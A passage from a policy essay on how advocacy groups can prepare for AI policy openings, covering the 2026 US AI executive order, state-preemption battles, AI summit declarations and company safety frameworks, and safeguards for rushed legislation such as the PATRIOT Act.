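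Between the evening of 20 May and the next morning, Trump spoke with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks had left his post as White House AI adviser in March but still attended briefings on the order, where he reportedly said he would not oppose the testing framework. He then told Trump that voluntary vetting could become licensing in practice, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Semafor reported that some people at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff were also sympathetic to the callers. Trump cancelled the signing within hours.

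Groups on the other side had prepared too. That week, more than 60 of Trump's conservative supporters signed a letter asking him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. On 22 May, the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing before release. Since a poll takes more than a day to plan and run, the institute had presumably begun it before the cancellation. Because of the poll, Kahn's article featured the institute's figures and its head of US policy, but there is no sign that the poll influenced the White House.

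Trump signed the order on 2 June, without a ceremony. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, lists two notable differences from the May draft. The signed version cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30 (some in the industry had wanted 14) and added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with the shorter period and with keeping the framework voluntary, and reports that he and a White House economic official pushed for language ruling out mandatory licensing. But the May draft already made the framework voluntary and contained the no-licensing clause word for word, so if Sacks won those two points, he did so before the cancelled signing. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded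 that Sacks "won the battle of delaying the executive order" but lost the war, because practically the same document became policy twelve days later.

So even three men who could reach the president by phone changed little more than a number at the last minute. Groups without that access have more reason to work on the early drafts, while the order's structure can still change. It is also hard to credit any outside campaign with the order's existence, because Mythos had alarmed the Treasury and the largest developers were willing to cooperate. Several had already agreed with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing body, to give the government early access. EY dates the announcement of those agreements to 5 May.

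### What agencies did with the order

Think tanks and law firms responded quickly. The day after the signing, the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026) collected reactions from the council's experts. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for 30 days of government access in their release plans. These responses could not change the signed text, but they could help the officials who had to carry it out.

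Some of the most useful commentary identified difficult tasks. Ferren and Nguyen discussed two in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*. Nguyen thought the hardest would be defining a "covered frontier model", since a narrow definition would exclude dangerous models and a broad one would overwhelm the few people able to test them. Ferren pointed out that finding software flaws is often easier than getting water plants and school districts to install the patches, and that the government had cut its cybersecurity workforce. A group with a workable definition or a patching plan could have offered it to an agency that week.

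Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5, Anthropic's public model, and the more restricted Mythos 5. The department had heard that Amazon researchers could get round Fable 5's safeguards, and it reportedly gave Anthropic as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to government-vetted organisations and said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026).

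*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the supposedly voluntary programme was really a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, likewise called it voluntary "in name only". Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully create mandatory licensing by order without a supporting statute. These views are compatible, since a company with a legal right to refuse a test may still agree to it because the same government can restrict its exports.

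The agencies' deadlines had mixed results. The order gave the Treasury until 2 July to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would pool reports of newly found software flaws. The White House announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, but did not say which agency would run it day to day (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). Experts told Geller that the government had promised too much, though the project could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026).

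Officials finished the model-testing framework by its 1 August deadline but declined to publish it. On 4 August they went through it with invited companies. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework left out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell, including which models it covers.

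The period after signing normally gives outsiders their best chance, but here only invited companies could see the main text. Others could still publish their own proposals. The Atlantic Council article on Fable 5 recommends that the government make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before shutting down a public model, and send it to Congress within 48 hours. It also recommends that any emergency order expire after 30 days unless officials renew it with new evidence. The 30-day limit would not have shortened a 19-day shutdown, but Anthropic could have contested a written finding.

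In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue that the government should build its own capacity before the next alarming model appears. They think Mythos was relatively easy to handle because companies could patch their software within weeks. Defences against an engineered disease would take far longer, and nobody can recall an open model after its release. Without tests designed for open models, they warn, officials may see a ban as their only choice. They also advise libertarians to prepare narrow measures of their own, since arguing for no action will sometimes fail.

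More openings followed in the autumn. On 29 September, the White House unveiled another executive order and an accord with industry (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Five days later, Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups (Geller 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). The task force is an obvious place for a group that had no invitation in August to send a proposal.

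### The orders of 2021 and 2023

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity on 12 May 2021, five days after the Colonial Pipeline attack, but officials had been working on the order since the SolarWinds hack. A White House adviser had told reporters in February that executive action was coming.

The order's contents fit the SolarWinds breach much better than the pipeline attack. It set security standards for federal agencies and the companies that sell them software, and did little about privately owned infrastructure. The Transportation Security Administration addressed pipelines later that month in a directive issued under its existing powers. The pipeline attack drew attention to the order, but anyone who first proposed a pipeline rule on 8 May was too late to get it into the text.

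Outside groups could still contribute after the order was signed. It gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology 45 days to define "critical software". The institute asked for position papers within two weeks of the signing and received about 150, so a software company or university that already had a definition could send it in. The June 2026 order, by contrast, told agencies to design the testing framework with AI developers but did not require them to consult anyone else.

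Biden's order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, drew more on outside research. It required developers to report safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Researchers at universities, think tanks and AI companies had spent years studying whether governments could use computing power to decide which models to regulate. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped write the reporting requirements, and that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, the foundation behind the Horizon fellowships. RAND confirmed its involvement and said sharing its expertise with policymakers was part of its purpose. Critics raised much the same objection as they had to the fellowships.

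Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty after less than fifteen months, but some of the work behind it survived. The figure of 10²⁶ operations reappeared in California's 2025 law on frontier AI and in the FRONTIER Act. The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced days after the order, became CAISI, and the June 2026 order builds on its tests. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the 2026 order is a sturdier foundation for reviewing models because it provides for a benchmark to detect dangerous capabilities. A research group may achieve more by writing a definition that other drafters can reuse than by getting a paragraph into one president's order.

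### The attempt to stop states from regulating AI

Preparation can also mean being ready to block legislation. On 11 May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee published their part of a large tax and spending bill, including a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. Supporters argued that companies could not comply with 50 different sets of rules, and that a patchwork would slow American firms in their race with China. Opponents replied that Congress had passed no federal rules to replace the state laws.

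Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a "learning period" moratorium a year earlier. When Republicans took up a bill they were determined to pass, the moratorium's supporters had an argument that people in Washington had already heard.

Opponents had eleven days before the House vote. Forty state attorneys general from both parties sent Congress a letter on 16 May, and more than 140 organisations signed another. The House passed the bill by a single vote on 22 May with the ban still in it. Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted no.

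The Senate took longer, which gave the coalition time to grow. In early June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states objected to the ban, and 17 Republican governors did the same later that month. Children's safety groups, musicians and some of Trump's own supporters also joined. They disagreed about almost everything else in AI policy, but they could oppose the ban without agreeing on an alternative.

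Republicans were trying to pass the ban through a Senate budget procedure that requires only a simple majority but excludes provisions without a real effect on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money for broadband, which gave senators from rural states a new reason to object.

On 29 June, Cruz agreed a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. The ban would last five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on people's likenesses. Critics pointed out that the exemptions wouldn't cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The next day, Blackburn withdrew her support and moved to delete the ban, and early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

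The size of the majority overstates the Senate's opposition to the ban. Cruz himself voted to delete it because it had already lost. Days earlier, many of the same senators had been prepared to pass it as part of the larger bill.

### Why the ban failed and then came back

Preparation helped produce the Senate vote. The attorneys general could respond within five days because they already had an association, staff and a habit of writing joint letters. State legislators working on AI also knew one another. Tennessee's 2024 law gave Senator Blackburn, a Republican, something specific to defend, and people who had studied the text could show her staff the gap in the compromise within a day.

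Other causes may have mattered as much. The budget rules forced Cruz to offer an unpopular version, and the Senate's slower timetable gave opponents five extra weeks. The supporters had also prepared, and they won in the House. We can't know how the vote would have gone without the coalition, but the difference between the two chambers suggests that early letters were of limited use until a senator with influence over the bill had a reason to act on them.

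The victory did not last long. In late July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal funds. In November, House leaders tried to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill, and a draft executive order against state AI laws leaked. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to Congress within a week. House leaders gave up on adding the ban to the defence bill in early December, but Trump signed the order on 11 December.

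A president can't cancel state laws by decree, so the December order worked indirectly. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and agencies to look for ways to withhold certain funds. It also called for a proposal to Congress for a single federal standard. Unlike the leaked draft, the signed version specified that this proposal should spare state laws on child safety, data centres and state purchases of AI. The child safety exemption addressed one of the objections that had helped defeat the ban in July, which suggests that the ban's supporters had learned from that loss.

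The proposal was released on 20 March 2026. *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II* (treeofwoe, 2026), a sympathetic blog post, describes it as four pages of recommendations to Congress. By then the debate had shifted from whether to override state laws to which ones to override, and the later House drafts were correspondingly narrower. The White House was also less hostile to state rules than the order implied. In May 2026, Semafor reported that the White House had given OpenAI its approval to pursue regulation in the states.

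A group that defeats a provision should therefore keep its coalition's contact list and its analysis of the text, and work out where the idea could return. After July 2025, the likely routes for preemption were the next must-pass bill, an executive order and conditions on federal grants. Supporters of preemption tried all three within six months, and they could have used the same list of routes to plan their next attempt.

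### Answering a consultation in five weeks

Consultations are much more open than executive orders, but far more people compete for attention. On 6 February 2025, the White House science office and the National Science Foundation asked the public what the AI Action Plan should contain. People had 37 days, until 15 March, and sent more than 10,000 responses. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take one official about 42 working weeks. The Geneva summit consultation was tiny, so a response to it was much more likely to be read carefully.

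The 2025 request was also only a request for information, so the officials writing the Action Plan had no duty to consider or answer the comments. When a US agency proposes a binding rule, it generally has to consider the comments and answer the significant ones, or a court may strike the rule down. A group with time for one submission should usually comment on a proposed binding rule instead of a request for information.

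If the group responds to a request like this one and has one main writer, it could divide the 37 days as follows.

1. **Days 1–3: read the notice and decide whether to answer.** The 2025 notice set a limit of 15 pages and asked people to state that the government could reuse their words without attribution. That was an invitation to write sentences an official could copy.
2. **Days 4–8: choose one or two requests.** For each, name the agency that would act, its legal power and the first thing it should do. Most of this should come from memos the group already has.
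3. **Days 9–20: write about four pages.** Put the request in the first paragraph and the evidence behind it.
4. **Days 21–27: get criticism.** Ask a former official whether the agency could really do this, and an expert who disagrees to look for errors. Tell allies which points the group is making, because ten copies of one letter give officials only one argument.
5. **Days 28–34: approve and submit.** This leaves three days for a failed upload or a director on holiday.
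6. **Afterwards: send it to people.** Publish the response and email the relevant page to the officials it names.

The government published the responses in April 2025 and the Action Plan on 23 July. The plan recommends more than 90 actions, including building federal capacity to respond to AI incidents. Researchers can compare the responses with the plan, but a match would not prove that a response influenced it, since officials may have heard the same idea in a meeting months earlier.

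The plan gave each group a new list of agencies to contact. If the plan included a group's proposal, the group could offer to help the agency responsible. Otherwise, it could look for a similar recommendation to attach its proposal to.

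## Preparing for a summit

An outside group can plan for a summit months ahead because it knows the date, but the subject can change with each host. Governments have held four global AI summits since 2023. Britain's AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, concentrated on the most capable models. South Korea kept safety on the agenda in Seoul in May 2024 and added innovation and inclusivity. France's AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025, was largely about investment and public benefit, and India's AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, covered a very wide range of topics. A group with a finished proposal on dangerous models therefore had two suitable summits within seven months, followed by two where it was hard to get attention for the proposal.

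### How governments negotiate a declaration

The host's officials usually write the first draft and send it to a senior official in each participating government, often called a sherpa. Governments return edits over several rounds, and disputed words stay in square brackets until someone concedes. Governments don't vote on the text, and any government whose signature the host badly wants can get a phrase removed, so the wording moves toward what the most reluctant of them will accept.

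Summit declarations are usually finished before ministers arrive. Britain published the Bletchley Declaration on the summit's first day, when 28 countries and the European Union had already agreed to it. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration on the first day, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement on the second, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A delegation that dislikes the final text can refuse to sign it but can rarely reopen it, because every other government would then want changes too.

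The best time to approach the host is before the first draft exists, when its staff are still looking for material to include. During the negotiating rounds, a group needs a friendly delegation to propose its wording. In the last two weeks, it can do little more than ask delegations to defend a phrase that is already in the draft.

### How company safety frameworks reached Seoul

The summits' clearest success for an outside group began with ARC Evals, a small Californian non-profit, now called METR, that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. On 26 September 2023 it published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). An AI company with such a policy states in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous for its current safeguards, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. For example, if tests showed that a model could help someone build a biological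 weapon, the company would withhold the model until it could reliably block such help. If it also couldn't protect the model from theft, it would stop developing more capable ones. METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, since a company would pause only if tests found a danger.

Officials took up the idea within weeks. Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had asked the leading companies for their safety policies that September. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* reproduces answers from a letter of 5 October under nine headings supplied by the government, starting with "Responsible Capability Scaling". The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published on 27 October, five days before Bletchley opened, also lists that item first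 among its recommended practices. Six companies published their policies the same day, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

These dates suggest that something other than METR's web page persuaded the officials. The government had its nine headings no more than nine days after the page appeared, and the page cites a speech by Donelan and a blog post by Anthropic on responsible scaling. METR had already been consulting several parties, and the British government's AI taskforce had announced a partnership with it earlier in September. As with the Solarium bills, the text helped because its writers already knew people who needed such a text.

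On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit (UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*). The table compares METR's five components with the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

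| Component | METR's proposal, September 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Specific findings that would make it unsafe to continue | Thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable |
| Protections | The safeguards needed to contain catastrophic risks | An account of how the company will keep risks within its thresholds |
| Evaluation | Procedures for catching early warning signs | Risk assessment before release and, "as appropriate", during training |
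| Response | A pause until safeguards improve | No development or release if safeguards can't keep risks below the thresholds |
| Accountability | Outsiders can check compliance and criticise the policy | An explanation of how, "if at all", outsiders take part |

The accountability component lost the most in negotiation. Under the Seoul text, a company could comply by explaining that no outsider was involved.

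The idea suited the summits because the host needed a concrete result and Anthropic had already adopted a policy, which made it hard to call the idea impractical. Companies also signed individually, so a reluctant company could stay out but couldn't weaken the text for the others by threatening to block it.

Governments made a similar promise at Seoul, but it achieved much less. According to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they promised to develop proposals on severe AI risks for discussion before the Paris summit. *AI risk thresholds*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, offered recommendations for Paris, but the Paris declaration set no thresholds.

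### What companies have done since

Four more organisations joined the original 16, bringing the total to 20 signatories by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's count. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed only 12 companies with a published framework, ten months after the deadline.

Publishing a framework is also much easier than writing a good one. Just before Bletchley opened, a rapid review by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the first six companies' policies with the 42 practices in the British government's paper, and found that the companies fell short of them. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* judged that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

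Under the Seoul text, companies can also rewrite their frameworks as long as they explain why. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, which had been central to the original idea. The Future of Life Institute criticised the change, but METR's 2023 proposal had allowed something similar. A company could continue if it thought its rivals' progress was too dangerous and it had exhausted the alternatives, provided it told its employees, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

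Frameworks that developers promised voluntarily at a summit have since entered law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the EU's code of practice also asks for one. METR had wanted this, since it described voluntary policies as a testbed for regulation and expected them to be insufficient alone. Critics of regulation could reasonably see the same history as a warning that a voluntary promise at a summit may become compulsory within two years.

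### Bletchley and Paris from the outside

Most civil society groups lacked the access to Bletchley that METR had. The British government invited a limited number of academics and organisations. In an open letter just before the summit, more than 100 groups and individuals, including trade unions, called it a missed opportunity. They complained that a closed event dominated by large technology companies had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. A host that wants quick results will probably turn to people it already knows, leaving other groups to make their case from outside.

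The organisers of the Paris summit consulted far more widely, hearing from over 11,000 citizens and 200 expert organisations. Respondents brought up risk thresholds and companies' accountability for their promises. But President Trump had taken office three weeks before the summit, and Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the final declaration, while the United States and Britain refused. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. The two governments gave such different public reasons that a late edit probably couldn't have satisfied both.

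### Ranking what to ask for after Paris

Two think tanks, Renaissance Numérique in France and The Future Society, used the Paris summit to find out what civil society groups most wanted. *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire et al., 2025) describes how 61 people at a side event on 11 February 2025 proposed ways to fill gaps in AI governance. The organisers condensed these proposals into 15 priorities and then into ten, which 44 organisations ranked between 15 and 25 February. A first place earned 10 points, a second place 9, and so on, and each priority's score is the average of its points.

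| Rank | Mechanism | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legally binding "red lines" that ban certain AI systems | 7.25 |
| 2 | Independent audits, with penalties for breaking safety commitments | 6.52 |
| 3 | Crisis management and rapid-response plans | 5.98 |
| 4 | Protection for whistleblowers | 5.27 |
| 5 | A strong role for civil society | 4.73 |
| 6 | Support for the network of AI safety institutes | 4.36 |
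| 7 | Regular independent scientific reports | 4.21 |
| 8 | Large "AI for Good" projects | 3.77 |
| 9 | Sustainability, equity and labour protections | 3.57 |
| 10 | Regular high-level AI summits | 3.16 |

Jeanmaire and colleagues call the scores a measure of consensus, but the same average can result from broad agreement or from a split between enthusiasts and sceptics. Some respondents seem to have left options unranked, since the ten scores add up to 48.8 and full rankings would give 55. The sample was small, anonymous and self-selected, and it provides little information about groups that want less regulation.

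The exercise is still a useful model for coalitions because it took only two weeks and gave organisations an idea of which requests their allies would support before anyone drafted a text. It doesn't show which requests governments can grant at a summit. A non-binding declaration can't create the legally binding red lines that ranked first, but governments could agree on a crisis contact list or a common incident form without new law, and either would help with the third priority.

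Jeanmaire and colleagues recommended that India's summit set up working groups on red lines and check whether companies had kept their earlier promises. They expected the summit in November 2025, but it took place three months later, so even a summit's date can move. The New Delhi declaration contained no concrete commitments. Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) attributes part of the disappointment to a programme that covered nearly every AI topic, which left discussions too scattered for a broad coalition to form. The organisation advises civil society to concentrate on what is achievable within two years, such as a standard way to report AI incidents.

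### What is known about Geneva

The next summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Geneva's Palexpo centre, a little over six months from now. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". According to BAKOM, the summit's two priorities are using AI for prosperity and progress, and encouraging trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The person to reach is Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN. She is responsible for overall coordination and for encouraging possible initiatives and outcomes, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The communications ministry leads the preparations, working closely with the foreign ministry.

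*Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace, 2026) is the best guide to what the hosts have heard so far. It summarises 55 consultation submissions and a round table of 42 people. It recommends a few reusable tools instead of another declaration of principles, and advises against a universal treaty process. Its five priority areas are trusted infrastructure, practical governance tools, AI literacy, human rights, and access for smaller states. Catastrophic risk from frontier AI is not among them, so a group promoting open models starts from a stronger position than one that wants limits on training. The agenda could still change, because most of the participants were based in Switzerland and gave their views before Anthropic's Mythos and the July hack had changed the debate elsewhere.

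### A timetable for the next six months

The months below are suggestions for a small group that wants governments to agree on how developers report serious AI incidents.

| When | What the group does |
|---|---|
| December–January | Contacts Gianotti's team and both ministries, and proposes a preparatory event |
| January–February | Sends the host two sentences of text and one page of explanation |
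| February–April | Finds two or three governments willing to propose the text |
| April–early June | Answers delegations' questions about the drafts and defends the key words |
| 21–22 June | Records who signed and what they said about it |
| From July | Checks what each signatory has done |

**Contact with the host.** Switzerland approves outside meetings as official "Road to Geneva" events. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* advertised one such event, a one-day conference near Lausanne on 10 November. A group that can't afford a conference can attend the informal monthly lunches for diplomats and experts described in Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI*. The Swiss Federal Council has ruled out any influence for sponsors on the summit's agenda or political outcomes.

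**Short text.** A usable sentence names who will act, what they will do and by when: "We will agree a common format for reporting serious AI incidents before the 2028 summit." The group should decide in advance which words it can give up. If a delegation objects to "agree", "develop" might do, but without the date nobody can say later that the promise is overdue. The Swiss consultation already suggests incident-reporting formats as a possible tool, so the covering note can present the sentence as something the host's contributors asked for.

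The second sentence should be one that companies can sign separately, such as a promise to publish, by the same date, their procedures for reporting incidents to governments. In the earlier worked example, a line in the Geneva declaration was worth only 5 points out of 100. A signed promise with a deadline, like the one in Seoul, would probably be worth more, and it wouldn't require the United States and China to agree on the wording.

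**Allied delegations.** The Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider asked contributors to identify likely opponents as well as partners, so a group should bring the hosts a list of each. Contributors named Canada, Singapore, Japan and South Korea among the likely partners. Others may come from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that Switzerland chaired in 2026. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke for about 40 countries when he called for human-centred AI governance in July, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Many of the same diplomats are likely to attend the United Nations' second dialogue on AI governance in New York in May 2027 (Wang and Chen, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*). The Geneva text may be nearly final by then, so the New York meeting is a better time to defend existing wording than to propose new wording.

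**Holding signatories to their commitments.** GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace want the hosts to set up a follow-up mechanism before the summit begins. A group can prepare its own in case they don't. METR's public list of company frameworks is a good model because anyone can see which signatories are missing. The group's list should also record whether each document contains what the signatory promised, since several companies met the Seoul deadline with frameworks that lacked clear thresholds. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit (Swissinfo, 2026), and its officials will be looking for material well before then. A first check of the commitments in January 2028 would give them a list of unkept promises to work from.

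## Keeping rushed policy accurate, accountable and lasting

A law that Congress passes in a hurry can bind people for decades, unlike a vague sentence in a summit declaration, which does little harm because it binds nobody. This is the basis of the main objection to rapid-response work. Critics argue that speed rewards whoever already has a list of policies they want and shuts out the people a law will affect. The resulting law may be wrong, or the next government may undo it.

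### The USA PATRIOT Act

The USA PATRIOT Act widened the US government's surveillance powers and tightened its rules on money laundering. It became law on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The Bush administration rushed it through Congress without the usual procedure, according to Wong's *The Making of the USA PATRIOT Act I* (2005). The Senate held two hearings, limited debate on its main bill to four hours and let only one senator offer amendments. The two chambers also skipped the conference where they normally reconcile their versions of a bill.

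The House Judiciary Committee had approved a more cautious bill 36 to 0, but on the day of the floor vote the House leadership replaced it with a text closer to the Senate's. A law professor complained in History News Network's *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (2005) that most House Democrats got a copy only shortly before voting.

Several of the main powers were extensions of existing ones or revivals of older proposals.

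| Power | Before the attacks | What the Act did | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roving wiretaps, which follow a target who changes phones (section 206) | Police could use them for ordinary crimes | Allowed them in foreign-intelligence cases | Expired in March 2020 |
| Secret orders for records (section 215) | Covered four kinds of business, including hotels and car hire, and required specific facts about the person | Covered "any tangible things" and required much less evidence | Congress tightened it in 2006 and 2015; expired in March 2020 |
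| Identity checks on bank customers (Title III) | Regulators had proposed a "Know Your Customer" rule, which drew over 300,000 comments | Made similar checks a legal duty | Still in force |

The details of the two surveillance powers come from Liu's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (2021). The comparison with the bank rule comes from a critical paper, *The Undue Burdens of the Bank Secrecy Act*, but the Congressional Research Service also notes that several earlier Congresses had examined money-laundering law without finding enough support to change it.

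An old proposal isn't necessarily a bad one. In *The USA PATRIOT Act*, a pamphlet defending the law, the Justice Department pointed out that investigators had used roving wiretaps against drug dealers for years. Congress also made substantial changes to the department's draft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act*.

One of the changes was a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless Congress renews it. Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, Edgar (2005) recalled in *Memo to Interested Persons Outlining What Congress Should Do* that Congress added the clause because members of both parties had reservations about civil liberties. Sixteen provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005.

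The clause did less than its supporters had hoped. After a short extension, Congress renewed all sixteen provisions in March 2006 and made fourteen of them permanent. *The Patriot Act and the Surveillance Society* describes that debate as taking place "in virtually complete darkness", because the administration released almost nothing about how it had used the powers. The public learned only in 2013, through leaks, that the National Security Agency was using section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The next expiry date, in June 2015, gave critics leverage. The powers lapsed for a day, and Congress renewed them only with new limits. They lapsed again on 15 March 2020, while Congress was busy with the coronavirus. Congress did not revive them, though investigators could still use them in cases that had begun earlier.

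The PATRIOT Act therefore supports much of the objection, but not the idea that rushed laws are soon undone. Most of the Act survived, including parts that few legislators had read. (President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which lasted less than fifteen months, is a better example of quick reversal.) People who draft laws in a crisis should assume that a mistake may still be law twenty years later.

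### Would somebody else write the law anyway?

The usual reply to the objection is that a crisis will produce some policy whatever outsiders do, so a group that refuses to prepare leaves others to write it. gabsherm uses the PATRIOT Act to make this case.

The evidence supports only part of the reply. A crisis doesn't always produce a law. More than four months after the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, Congress had passed none of the bills that their sponsors presented as a response. When a law does come, people with a draft ready have an advantage, but so do people with power. In September 2001, more than 150 organisations agreed in nine days on ten principles for protecting civil liberties, but legislators couldn't paste principles into a bill. The House committee did have a finished bill with unanimous support, and that bill also lost.

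The reply therefore supports having a draft ready, but gives little reason to push it through in a week. Preparation can also help a group slow down or amend somebody else's bill. The sunset clause was a success of this kind, and it was worth having even though it had little effect for fourteen years.

### Six safeguards and the time they take

The times in this table are rough suggestions for a small group with one bill.

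| Safeguard | Time in a calm month | Extra time in a crisis, before the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the draft | 4 weeks for comments | None |
| Declare funders | 1 day | 1 hour |
| Ask opponents to review it | 2 weeks | 1 day |
| Add expiry and review clauses | 1 day | Half a day |
| Narrow the triggers for emergency powers | 1 week | 2 days |
| Consult after enactment | None | None, but 3 to 12 months afterwards |

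These steps would add less than four days, even for a group that did none of them before the crisis. Congress took 45 days over the PATRIOT Act, so lack of time is a weak excuse for skipping them.

Publishing a draft early gives people time to find its faults, but it isn't always possible. In April 2008, publishing the US Treasury's plan to buy bad mortgages might have set off a panic. But officials could have published general rules for overseeing any emergency bailout. Congress would then have had oversight clauses ready for the 2008 bank rescue, instead of having to write them in late September. Lawmakers may still ignore the objections people raise. The 300,000 comments on the bank-customer rule did not stop Congress from enacting something similar.

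When an organisation names its funders, officials can better judge whose interests its proposal serves. Each organisation that publicly endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act could have added a line naming its largest donors and any AI companies in which those donors had invested. Voluntary declarations work only for groups that want to be open. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours light regulation of AI, routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

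Review by opponents would have improved section 215 of the PATRIOT Act. The section doesn't mention libraries, but librarians saw that the FBI could use it to find out what people read, and they objected so strongly that it became known as the "library provision". In 2006 Congress added a rule that one of three senior FBI officials must approve any request for library records. The drafters could probably have got the same suggestion by phoning the librarians in October 2001. The reviewer should be someone who wants the bill to fail, since allies tend to see what they hope is in the text. A group that fears a leak can send the reviewer only the definitions and the enforcement powers.

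An expiry clause works best with a duty to publish information before the vote on renewal. For section 215, Congress could have required the government to disclose, six months before the expiry date, what kinds of records it was collecting and roughly how many people they covered. That would have given the 2006 debate some factual basis. Expiry dates can also cause useful laws to lapse. A widely supported law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats lapsed on 30 September 2025, as a government shutdown began, and Congress took six weeks to revive it.

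Narrow triggers matter most when a law lets officials stop something at once, as critics of the model health powers act argued. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe AI models and would override state AI laws. Because "unsafe" could mean almost anything, the bill could name the dangerous abilities that count, and adopt the written finding and 30-day limit that the Atlantic Council proposed after the Fable 5 shutdown. But a trigger can also be too narrow. The AI Kill Switch Act excluded testing, so it would not have covered the July hack. A sensible check is to test the wording against three past incidents that it should cover and three harmless events that it shouldn't. Most of the two days in the table are for this check.

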